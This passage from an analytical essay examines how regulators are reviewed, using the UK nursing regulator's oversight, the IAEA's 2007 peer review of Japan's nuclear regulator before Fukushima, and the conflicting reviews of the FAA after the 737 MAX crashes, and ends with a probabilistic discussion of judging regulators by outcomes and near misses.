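The PSA also concluded from the same 40 cases that the NMC's policies did not lead to different outcomes for different groups. This conclusion is less defensible, because 40 cases are too few to establish it. The NMC's own research had already found such differences in 2020 and 2022. The next phase of that research, in June 2025, found evidence of bias in how the NMC treated Black professionals compared with White ones, and men compared with women.

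The NMC's drop from 17 Standards met to 11 the next year also came largely from other people's evidence, namely Afzal's findings, the whistleblower's disclosures and problems the NMC had found itself. For example, the NMC discovered that about 350 graduates of one university course had joined the register without completing the required practice hours. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop happened because the NMC got worse in 2023/24 and how much because the PSA learned about old problems.

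The clearest case of a long-standing problem came to light in February 2026. NMC staff were supposed to refer high-risk or borderline applications from people who had declared a health condition or criminal conviction to a senior official called an assistant registrar, but for years they had not done so. According to Newswav's *Scandal-hit nursing regulator still failing to address problems*, a staff whistleblower reported this, and the NMC then reviewed 18,060 applications made over 12 years and concluded that 15 people on its register should not have been there.

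For at least part of that time, the PSA found that the NMC met every standard for registration. A random audit would almost certainly have missed the 15 people, who accounted for about one in 1,200 applications. But a reviewer who checked who had made the decisions in a few dozen high-risk files might well have noticed that the assistant registrars were not involved.

### More frequent reviews and new Standards

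Afzal's team recommended that the PSA return to detailed annual reviews of the NMC, with randomly selected cases from every stage. More frequent reviews would probably not have been enough, because the NMC also met 17 Standards in 2020/21, before the lighter cycle began. The PSA's *Performance Review*, an evaluation of the lighter cycle's first year, lists nine intended benefits, including faster reports, clearer reports and a smaller burden on regulators, but finding problems that earlier reviews had missed is not among them.

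The PSA agreed to watch the NMC more closely. At the government's request, it set up an oversight group that includes representatives of the four UK governments, professional bodies and patients. It also carried out a second periodic review straight after the first, and this time its auditors chose higher-risk cases. A targeted sample cannot show how common bad decisions are across the caseload, but it is much more likely to find some.

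In March 2026 the PSA published new Standards, which took effect on 1 July. They put more emphasis on governance, leadership and organisational culture, according to NHS Employers' *Professional Standards Authority introduces new standards*. How much they help will depend on what the PSA accepts as evidence. The NMC already had admirable written values, which were also displayed on a mosaic that staff at one London office walked past every day. Afzal's team learned from confidential interviews with staff that these values were often not followed.

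### Nine out of eighteen

When the 2023/24 results came out in June 2025, the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) said it was "on the road to recovery" (*NMC already improving following PSA Performance Review for 2023–2024*, 2025). Its score was lower in the Professional Standards Authority's next review, *Nursing and Midwifery Council Performance Review 2024/25* (2026), which covers the whole of 2025. The NMC met only nine Standards in that review.

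The PSA's auditors judged that the NMC had closed six of 42 higher-risk cases too early, and this time the NMC failed Standard 16. That is 14% of the cases, close to the 17% of screening cases that had concerned the auditors a year before, when the NMC passed. The two samples are small and the auditors chose them differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they show that a verdict limited to "met" or "not met" can change without good evidence that decisions have become worse.

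Screening at the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) got faster in 2025, but investigations and hearings did not. The NMC publicised the faster screening so often that the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) thought its reporting could mislead. The NMC also still relied on universities' unverified statements about the quality of their own courses. The PSA was encouraged by the new leaders' commitment but had not yet seen significant evidence of overall improvement. In its reply, *New NMC accelerates change and improvement* (2026), the NMC welcomed the recognition of its new leadership.

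One episode resembled that of the barrister's report of 2018. In 2025 the consultancy PwC examined the NMC's fitness-to-practise process, and the PSA asked several times to see the results. The NMC first refused without giving a reason, then said the report was commercially sensitive, and later said there was no report, only a very detailed set of slides. It has since admitted handling the request badly. The PSA could only criticise the NMC for withholding the slides, whereas Levine's Sentinel would have had a legal right to them.

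The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) plans a third consecutive periodic review, due by the end of March 2027. This review will still use the old Standards, because the PSA does not expect to publish its first review under the new ones until September 2027.

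## International peer review of Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Peers from other countries check a nuclear regulator against a list of standards, but only when its government invites them. The Professional Standards Authority checks British health regulators against a similar list, and it doesn't need their consent.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, writes safety standards for nuclear power and helps countries apply them. In 2006 it combined several older services into the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. A government that wants a review first agrees on its scope with the IAEA. The regulator then answers a questionnaire and assesses itself against the IAEA's standards. Senior regulators from other countries read the self-assessment, interview staff, watch an inspection and compare what they find with the standards. They make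 recommendations and milder suggestions, and identify "good practices" for other countries to copy. Some years later the government can invite a follow-up review to check its progress.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from one another, and as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The IAEA accepts that countries will organise regulation differently. The service's stated aims include broadening the reviewers' experience and telling other countries about good practices.

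### Six days in June 2007

Japan invited a mission to examine its regulation of nuclear power plants, excluding radiation protection. Ten experts from nine countries visited from 25 to 30 June 2007, after a smaller team did preparatory work in February. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led the mission.

The international reviewers examined a system in which several organisations shared responsibility for nuclear safety. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), founded in 2001, had about 350 people working on nuclear safety. It was attached to Japan's energy agency, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and both the energy agency and the ministry promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, supervised NISA and rechecked its licensing work. Another organisation, with about 460 staff, carried out some of the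 inspections.

In February the preparatory team wanted the mission to have "sufficient contact with reality", which meant hearing from people other than the regulator. It mentioned power companies, local governments and non-governmental organisations, then settled the list with NISA. In June the reviewers visited a nuclear power station and met the energy agency, the power companies' federation and an industry institute. Their list of visits includes no local governments or non-governmental organisations, so they did not hear from the people most likely to say that NISA was too close to the industry.

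The reviewers gave NISA their draft at lunchtime on Friday, discussed it with officials that evening and the next morning, and presented their conclusions on Saturday afternoon. Officials need a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, and Gloster also showed hers to the people she criticised. But she had spent more than a year reviewing how one firm was regulated, while Lacoste's team had less than a week in Japan to review the regulation of every nuclear power plant in the country.

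The team listed 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions. It praised Japan for continually updating its nuclear laws after incidents, and the IAEA repeated this praise in a later history, *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. The team also praised NISA's recruitment and training, its investigation of major incidents, and its programme for managing relations with companies and the public. The table shows five of the weaknesses the team identified.

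| Weakness in 2007 | What the reviewers proposed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had overlapping roles | Clarify the roles, especially in writing safety guides | Recommendation |
| Inspectors could question staff and demand documents only at set times | Give them access at any time | Recommendation |
| NISA's power to shut a badly run plant was unclear unless equipment was at fault | Clarify the power | Recommendation |
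| The law did not clearly reflect NISA's independence from the energy agency | Consider making this clearer in future | Suggestion |
| No law dealt with accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand | Continue to develop an approach to them | Suggestion |

The reviewers' first recommendation was that NISA take the main responsibility for the guides it used to judge applications to build reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission had written those guides, and it also checked NISA's reviews of the applications. If a guide was out of date, both bodies would apply the same outdated test, and it was unclear which of them should have updated it.

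They also reported that the two bodies had never taken conflicting positions on a licence. That might mean that NISA did its work well or that the second check added little, but they did not discuss which.

### "Effectively independent"

The IAEA's standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any organisation that promotes nuclear technology. The reviewers concluded that NISA met this requirement, although it was attached to such an organisation. They pointed out that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and that the ministry had based its strategic plan on this priority. The same minister was in charge of promoting nuclear power and signed the licences for new reactors.

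Some of the best evidence against this conclusion appears in the team's chapter on staffing. NISA's "policy makers" were career officials of the ministry who expected to move between its departments, and might spend only three years at NISA. An official who upset the promoters of nuclear power could soon be working for them. NISA's technical "experts" stayed longer, but most came from the private sector, including companies that built or ran reactors. The reviewers disliked the rotation because NISA lost knowledge and experience when officials left. They suggested that NISA consider other rotation patterns, particularly for senior managers, but did not connect rotation with independence.

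The reviewers' impression was that NISA tended to "direct and overrule operating organizations" instead of listening to them, not that it was soft on the companies. They suggested that it build more trust. Their impression may have been accurate. A regulator can be domineering about welds and paperwork and still give way when a safety measure would cost a company a lot of money.

The team also knew that power companies had deceived their regulators by covering up incidents and falsifying data. One of them was the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The ministry had ordered the whole industry to investigate its past, and the reviewers called this "a most positive example of a successful fact finding effort". The investigation did bring out a lot of new information, but the reviewers might also have asked why NISA had depended on whistleblowers and the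 companies' own confessions to learn what had happened at the plants.

### What Japan did before March 2011

Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, admitted in 2016 that Japan had never acted on the 2007 mission's recommendation on inspections, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). NISA also remained part of the ministry.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Without cooling, the cores of three reactors melted. The Japanese government appointed an Investigation Committee, and its findings show how badly the division of roles had worked. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its emergency guide to bring it closer to the IAEA's standards, and discussed a zone around each plant where the authorities would take precautions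 early in an accident. According to the committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), the zone was left out of the guide after coordination between NISA and the commission. The committee also found that regulators had known they should review Japan's guides against the IAEA's standards but had mostly failed to do so.

In 2007, one of the team's mildest proposals concerned accidents worse than a plant was designed to withstand. The reviewers noted that the law did not cover such accidents because Japan considered its plants safe enough already, and that companies prepared for them voluntarily. According to the Investigation Committee, these preparations covered only faults that began inside the plant, and no one had planned for an earthquake or tsunami in the same way. The possibility of a natural disaster and a nuclear accident happening together was raised at the government's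 disaster council three days before the 2011 earthquake.

Carrying out all ten recommendations probably would not have prevented the accident. Clarifying roles and giving inspectors more freedom would not have led to the generators being moved to higher ground. Serious work on the suggestion about severe accidents might have helped, but the reviewers had only asked NISA to "continue" that work, which implied that it was going reasonably well. They did not include this suggestion among the five proposals they wanted NISA to treat as urgent. In three of those five, they also told NISA to continue something.

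The IAEA did not send a follow-up mission before the accident. A government has to ask for one, and Japan did not receive another mission of this type until 2016.

### Did the reviewers miss the problem?

In July 2012 an independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, published its report on the Fukushima accident. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired the commission. It had the legal power to demand documents, and it interviewed more than 1,100 people. It called the relationship between the regulators and the industry a typical example of "regulatory capture", and said that the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear energy and the power companies "was a mockery".

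In one of the commission's examples, regulators told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked them to write the justification. In another, both NISA and TEPCO knew by 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. Hindsight does not explain why regulators asked companies to justify their own exemption, though it may make such episodes look worse.

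Lacoste's team called NISA "effectively independent" in 2007, but the Diet's commission reached the opposite conclusion in 2012. The IAEA had already changed its position. It sent experts to Japan in May 2011 and called for a more independent system of regulation, and the government responded with a plan to remove NISA from the ministry. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that June that the ministry in reality had strong influence over NISA.

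The 2007 peer reviewers found some problems that Japan ignored, but they misjudged others. They correctly and plainly reported that inspectors had limited access, so Japan deserves the blame for not acting. They understood the gap in the rules on severe accidents but treated it as minor. They had most of the relevant facts about the regulator's independence but drew the wrong conclusion.

The government's Investigation Committee agreed that it was hard to say NISA had done its job, but put less emphasis on capture than on NISA's shortage of people for international work and a "myth of safety". This was a belief, shared by companies and the government, that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Davies made a similar argument about groupthink among financial regulators. If the myth was the main cause, NISA might have made the same mistakes even outside the ministry. But the two explanations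 are compatible, because regulators can more easily hold a belief that saves an industry money when they work for a ministry that promotes that industry.

The four separate commissions that investigated Fukushima also faced some suspicion. Each one's sponsors expected the others to be biased, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, an article comparing their reports. Still, the Diet's commission and the government's committee agreed that the regulators had performed badly, and neither depended on NISA's goodwill for its evidence.

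The 2007 reviewers depended heavily on Japan, which decided what they would examine, supplied most of the documents and helped choose whom they met. They also had diplomatic reasons to be gentle, since they would meet the same Japanese officials at international conferences and their own agencies could expect to be reviewed in turn. France, whose regulator Lacoste already headed, had received the first full mission only a year earlier.

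Relying on fixed standards adds to the problem. A reviewer can compare Japanese law with the IAEA's standard and see that inspectors have no right to enter a plant at any time. Reviewers can check a regulator's legal independence in the same way, and NISA largely met the standard. But they cannot tell from a statute whether an official will order a powerful company to spend heavily on protection against a tsunami that may never come. To judge that, they would have had to take a few cases in which safety was expensive and trace who proposed the measure, who objected and who gave way. Even a team with only six days could have examined one or two such cases.

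A tougher review service might receive fewer invitations, and no international inspector can force a government to open its regulator's files. Voluntary review also has some value when a government wants to improve, because officials are more likely to be honest about their difficulties with colleagues who are there to help. The 2007 reviewers learned about several serious weaknesses this way.

### A financial parallel in Ireland

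The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses countries' financial systems in a similar way. It sends a team to examine the banks and compare their supervision with international standards. In 2006 its team reported that Ireland's banks were profitable and well capitalised. The team noted that house prices and household debt were growing, but its stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with bad economic conditions, suggested that the main banks could absorb a range of shocks. In 2008 the Irish government had to guarantee the banks' debts, and in 2010 it needed a rescue loan, partly from the IMF.

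In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's work, published a study of how the IMF had performed before the financial crisis. It blamed groupthink, among other things. IMF staff had felt uncomfortable challenging the authorities of rich countries, who had better data and many more specialists, and the office wondered whether this was a form of "intellectual capture". Consent was a problem here too, since the United States had not agreed to an assessment before the crisis. In 2010 the IMF made regular assessments compulsory for 25 countries and territories with important financial sectors, including Ireland, but an IMF economist may still find it hard to tell a respected central bank that it is wrong.

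### Missions to the new regulator

In September 2012, after the accident, Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new authority is attached to the environment ministry, but its commissioners make their own decisions. The merger resolved the overlap in roles more thoroughly than the 2007 team had asked.

The IAEA's next mission, from 10 to 22 January 2016, had a broader scope that included research reactors, radioactive waste and emergency planning, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The team of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff was twice as large as in 2007. It concluded that the new authority had shown independence and transparency, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, but needed more competent and experienced staff as reactors prepared to restart.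 The team also called for changes in the law and for stronger inspections. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's chairman, accepted the criticism of its inspections and staffing.

This time a follow-up mission, led by Ramzi Jammal of Canada's nuclear regulator, spent eight days in January 2020 checking what Japan had done. Jammal said Japan had made "considerable headway", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The team still saw gaps in how Japan protected workers from radiation and regulated the transport of radioactive material.

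More than 12 years passed between the first recommendation on inspections and an IAEA team's report of real improvement. The review method barely changed in that time. But the accident gave Japan a new regulator and a strong reason to heed the reviewers, and the follow-up mission gave officials a deadline for showing results. It is hard to say how much the follow-up added, because Japan might have reformed its inspections without it.

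The IAEA conducted another mission from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Karine Herviou, the IAEA's deputy director general for nuclear safety, came to Tokyo to close the mission, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Visit of Ms. Herviou, Deputy Director General* (2026).

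In March, two months before the report arrived, Japan's ambassador publicised the favourable part, telling the IAEA's board that the mission had observed a "highly independent regulator" (Kaifu's *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). That is stronger praise than NISA received in 2007, and the new authority has a better claim to it because, unlike NISA, it does not belong to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Peer reviewers can check this legal separation fairly easily, but the authority's independence in practice depends on what its commissioners do when a power company wants to restart an expensive reactor and the evidence on safety is uncertain.

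## Conflicting reviews of the US aviation regulator after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

After two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, four main reviews examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft. The FAA invited foreign aviation authorities to conduct one of them in 2019, after the crashes, whereas Japan had invited foreign experts to examine its nuclear regulator four years before the Fukushima accident. One of the four reviews judged the FAA's system effective, and the other three found serious faults in it.

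### How the FAA approved the aircraft

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a sensor on each plane gave false readings of the angle at which the plane met the air. Flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

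Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software relied on one of two sensors, and pilots were largely unaware that it existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on its way to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. This was a precursor event, a near miss of a kind that sometimes precedes serious harm. The captain did not record how the crew had regained control, so the next crew did not know.

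The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. In 2012 Boeing asked the agency to treat the MAX as a change to the 737, a design first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA concentrated on the parts that were new or affected by the changes.

The FAA also delegated some of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing had 1,399 of them by January 2020, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written for the Department of Transportation (DOT). The FAA at first kept 58 of the 93 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules and delegated 35, but it later delegated more. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

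### Four reviewers

The FAA's head of aviation safety commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led a team of 28 people from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including Indonesia's. The FAA members had not worked on certifying the MAX.

Elaine Chao, the Secretary of Transportation, appointed the five experts on the Special Committee. Democratic staff on the House transportation committee conducted an 18-month investigation. Chao and several members of Congress also asked the department's inspector general for a review. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) published a timeline without recommendations, then an audit with 14 recommendations in February 2021.

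| Reviewer | Main question | Evidence | Verdict on the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Did the flight controls meet the rules, and should certification change? | Briefings, and two weeks with compliance documents held by Boeing | Knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently |
| DOT Special Committee | How well does certification work, and how did the FAA apply it to the MAX? | Meetings with the FAA, Boeing, Airbus, NASA, unions and trade associations | Effective, but needs reform |
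| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | What went wrong in the MAX's design and certification? | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews, five hearings and whistleblowers | "Grossly insufficient oversight" |
| Department of Transportation OIG | Were the FAA's guidance and its oversight of delegation effective? | A timeline of the certification from 2012, then an audit | Followed its process, but misunderstood MCAS |

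The foreign authorities had more reason to be frank than the nuclear experts who visited Japan in 2007. Aviation authorities rely on each other's certifications, so a weakness at the FAA could endanger passengers in their own countries.

### Compliance and safety

The reviewers largely agreed that the FAA had followed its procedures. The Special Committee and the inspector general both concluded that it had, and the joint review found that it had followed the Changed Product Rule. However, Boeing's documents on MCAS were so fragmented that the joint review team found it hard to tell whether the software fully met the requirements.

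The reviews disagreed about how much it mattered that the procedures had been followed. The Special Committee counted this in the FAA's favour. Hart wrote in his cover letter that as aircraft become more complex, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". The House staff went further, arguing that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were clear evidence of a "fundamentally flawed" regulatory system. I think two crashes can't prove that much, although they do show that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still have a lethal flaw.

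MCAS shows how this could happen. Boeing's application listed 12 significant changes to the aircraft, and MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions". FAA rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for combinations of mechanical and human failure. Boeing and the FAA assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise a problem they had trained for and follow the checklist. Federal guidelines allowed pilots four seconds to respond. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees knew of this while acting for the FAA. The House staff found no evidence that they had told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to.

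The Special Committee based its favourable verdict partly on the safety record of American aviation. Between 1996 and 2019 the airline fatality rate fell from 80.9 to 0.6 deaths per 100 million passengers. With about a billion passengers a year, the 2019 rate means around six deaths, so it clearly excludes the 346 people killed in the two MAX crashes, which happened that fiscal year on foreign airlines. Even for American airlines, the improvement reflects better technology, training and procedures as well as the FAA's oversight. It is a real achievement, but weak evidence that the FAA could judge a new flight control system.

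The committee also asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for an entirely new certificate, and they all said no. The committee was relying on opinions about what would have happened, and many of the people it asked had worked on the certification or belonged to the industry. They may be right that repeating old checks would have added little. The joint review made a more useful proposal: examine how each change affects the whole aircraft, and set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety features.

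### What the reviewers saw

The reviews disagreed partly about facts. The Special Committee found that the FAA had appropriately decided how closely to involve itself in each part of the work, and stressed that the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the flight controls for years before delegating it. The joint review found that the FAA had limited involvement with MCAS and inadequate awareness of it.

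These findings are easier to reconcile given that some FAA staff knew more about MCAS than others. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail more at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the official who approved the removal later said nobody had mentioned the redesign, although the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it. The FAA could therefore be formally responsible for MCAS while the people making a decision about it lacked basic information.

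The evidence on pressure at Boeing supports the critics. The Special Committee described delegation as "well controlled", but recommended that the FAA and industry address concerns about possible undue pressure. The joint review heard of signs of such pressure on Boeing engineers doing the FAA's work. A whistleblower later gave House staff a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but a reviewer should at least have wanted to see the survey.

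The Special Committee's method made it less likely to find such evidence. The committee called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its job was to collect information without finding fault. This may have encouraged people to speak freely. But the House staff's strongest findings came from internal records, and engineers are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing emails to a committee, even one that has promised not to look for blame.

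Politicians quickly disagreed about the Special Committee's review. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the Special Committee defended a system in clear need of improvement, in a letter reproduced in the Senate committee's *Cantwell to Chao*. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the review dispelled the idea that certification was broken, according to Ripon Advance.

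The House staff blamed regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would go unaddressed. But much of the House report describes what Boeing concealed, and even a regulator that hasn't been captured can miss a danger that a company hides. The two explanations could both be true, since a captured regulator may ask too few questions to discover what a company hides.

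Both Democrats and Republicans criticized the FAA. An investigation ordered by Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX. It also found that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. A legal right to records is less useful if the agency's leaders can delay or discourage the people who provide them.

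The Department of Transportation OIG nevertheless found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also doubted that the FAA's system for overseeing Boeing's delegated staff could identify serious risks in future. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* that much work remained even after the FAA's first reforms.

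### The 2020 act and its slow implementation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The House investigation led to the law, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021). The act still let the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees, but the agency now had to approve each employee who would act for it. Manufacturers had to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and supervisors who interfered with employees acting for the FAA could face fines.

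The act also required the FAA to make manufacturers run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks across a company. The joint review had recommended considering such systems, and the Special Committee had wanted the FAA to make them mandatory. The reviewers could agree on remedies even though they disagreed about the FAA's performance. The FAA finished the rule in April 2024, more than three years after the act.

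Congress itself weakened one of the act's requirements. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 if they lacked a modern system that helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once. The 737 was Boeing's only airliner family without one. In December 2022, Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

In June 2026, the federal website that publishes reports by inspectors general still listed two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, though the FAA had agreed to both. One was to update the Changed Product Rule, which was also the subject of the joint review's first recommendation in 2019. The other was to set proper procedures for the FAA group that considers how pilots will operate a new aircraft.

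### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 carrying 177 people, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, that no one had recorded the removal, and that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

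In June 2025 the Board concluded that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause, because the FAA had not made sure that Boeing dealt with repeated failures to follow its own process for removing parts. The department's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion in an October 2024 audit, which found the FAA's processes ineffective at identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems and made 16 recommendations. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, had told senators in June 2024 that the agency's approach before the accident was too hands-off and relied too much on paperwork audits.

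The earlier reviews mostly concerned design certification, in which the regulator decides whether an aircraft will be safe if the manufacturer builds it as planned. MCAS was a dangerous design that Boeing built as intended. The door plug's design was acceptable, but Boeing assembled it wrongly, a problem that falls under production oversight, in which the regulator checks that the manufacturer follows the design. The Special Committee had expressly left production out of its review, and the joint review had concentrated on the flight controls.

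This only partly excuses the reviewers. The House staff had reported that Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory, warned Boeing in June 2018 that pressure to keep up production was harming quality and safety. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote. The staff devoted a chapter to production pressure but treated it mainly as Boeing's failing. The FAA's delegation also covered manufacturing, where 395 of the 1,399 Boeing employees who acted for the agency worked. The inspector general's 2021 warning about future risks was therefore partly relevant to production.

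Congress and the department had years to follow up. The inspector general's office began its audit of 737 and 787 production in 2022, well before the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight, but took more than two years to publish it. An expert panel that Congress had created in the 2020 act reported in February 2024 on safety culture and delegation at Boeing, and found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Both reviews covered roughly the right areas but were finished too late to help the passengers on the Alaska flight.

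The FAA responded to the accident by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and putting more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of the final safety checks on individual MAX and 787 aircraft, and in October it raised the production limit to 42. These decisions suggest that the FAA had gained confidence in Boeing, but they are not independent evidence that the FAA's own oversight had improved.

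### A separate accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board offers a different model from all four MAX reviews. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, and its five members are nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Like Levine's Sentinel, it has no past approvals to defend. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or order the FAA to act.

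The Board investigates the causes of accidents, which may include the FAA's actions, rather than setting out to evaluate the FAA. Its investigations produce detailed physical and documentary evidence, but they cover the FAA only when something has gone wrong. The Board's trigger for investigating is still better than the one for reviews of American bank failures, because it does not depend on the size of the loss. For example, the Board fully investigated the door plug accident even though no one died.

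The Board had a smaller role in the MAX investigations because, under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. Indonesia and Ethiopia led these two, and American investigators assisted. The Board still published recommendations in September 2019, before the joint review, the first of the four, had reported. The recommendations addressed the assumptions manufacturers make about how pilots respond to several alerts at once.

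The Board's other strength is that it follows up on its recommendations. The department must respond to each one within 90 days, and the Board publishes the correspondence and its verdict on whether the response is acceptable. It keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, and the outcome is public. The Special Committee and the joint review had no permanent staff to follow up on their recommendations. The FAA (2021) also addressed recommendations from the Board, the joint review, the Special Committee and Indonesia's investigators in a summary of its work on the MAX, but that was the FAA's own account of its response.

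Publishing the regulator's poor response does not force it to do better. In 2018 the Board recommended that airliners carry cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound instead of two. By late 2023 the FAA had proposed this only for newly built aircraft. A few weeks later the recorder on the Alaska flight recorded over the sound of the accident before anyone saved it. In May 2024 Congress ordered airlines to fit 25-hour recorders to existing airliners as well, within six years.

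## How to judge a regulator when results come late and are disputed

The Special Committee defended the Federal Aviation Administration by pointing to a 23-year fall in the airline fatality rate, while House staff pointed to two crashes. Both were judging the regulator by outcomes, which is difficult. Outcomes may come many years after the decisions that helped to cause them, many things besides the regulator affect them, and the worst ones are rare. People who agree about all of this may still want different things from the regulator. Each of these problems has only a partial solution.

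### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a good regulator allows one disaster in 50 years on average, and a poor regulator allows two. A reviewer doesn't know which kind a country has, and wants to know how much the past five years without a disaster count in the regulator's favour.

If disasters strike independently and at a steady rate, the probability of none in a given period is e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718. The good regulator's rate is 0.02 a year, so its chance of five years without a disaster is e^(−0.1), or 0.90. The poor regulator's rate is 0.04, so its chance is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. Dividing 0.90 by 0.82 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1, which measures how strongly the five years without a disaster favour the regulator being good rather than poor. A reviewer who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the regulator is good at about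 52.5%.

Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 150 clean years. A reviewer could instead look at 30 similar regulators for five years each, but that would mostly show whether the group as a whole is good, and a poor regulator could go unnoticed in a good group.

A disaster is only slightly better evidence than a period without one. The chance of at least one disaster in five years is 0.10 under the good regulator and 0.18 under the poor one, so a disaster shifts the odds towards the regulator being poor by about 1.9 to 1. A reviewer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still see a one in three chance that the regulator was good and had bad luck. Anyone who judged Japan's nuclear regulator only by the fact that the Fukushima accident happened would be in roughly this position. The strong evidence against it came from documents and interviews about what its officials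 had done.

### Counting near misses

A reviewer can also count precursor events, such as near misses, which are more common than disasters. Suppose a disaster happens on average once every 50 years under a good regulator and once every 25 years under a poor one, and precursors are 100 times as frequent. The reviewer would then expect two precursors a year under the good regulator and four under the poor one, or about 10 and about 20 over five years.

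| What happens in five years | Probability under the good regulator | Probability under the poor regulator | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.90 | 0.82 | Good, 1.1 to 1 |
| One or more disasters | 0.10 | 0.18 | Poor, 1.9 to 1 |
| Exactly 10 precursor events | 0.125 | 0.006 | Good, about 21 to 1 |
| Exactly 15 precursor events | 0.035 | 0.052 | Poor, 1.5 to 1 |
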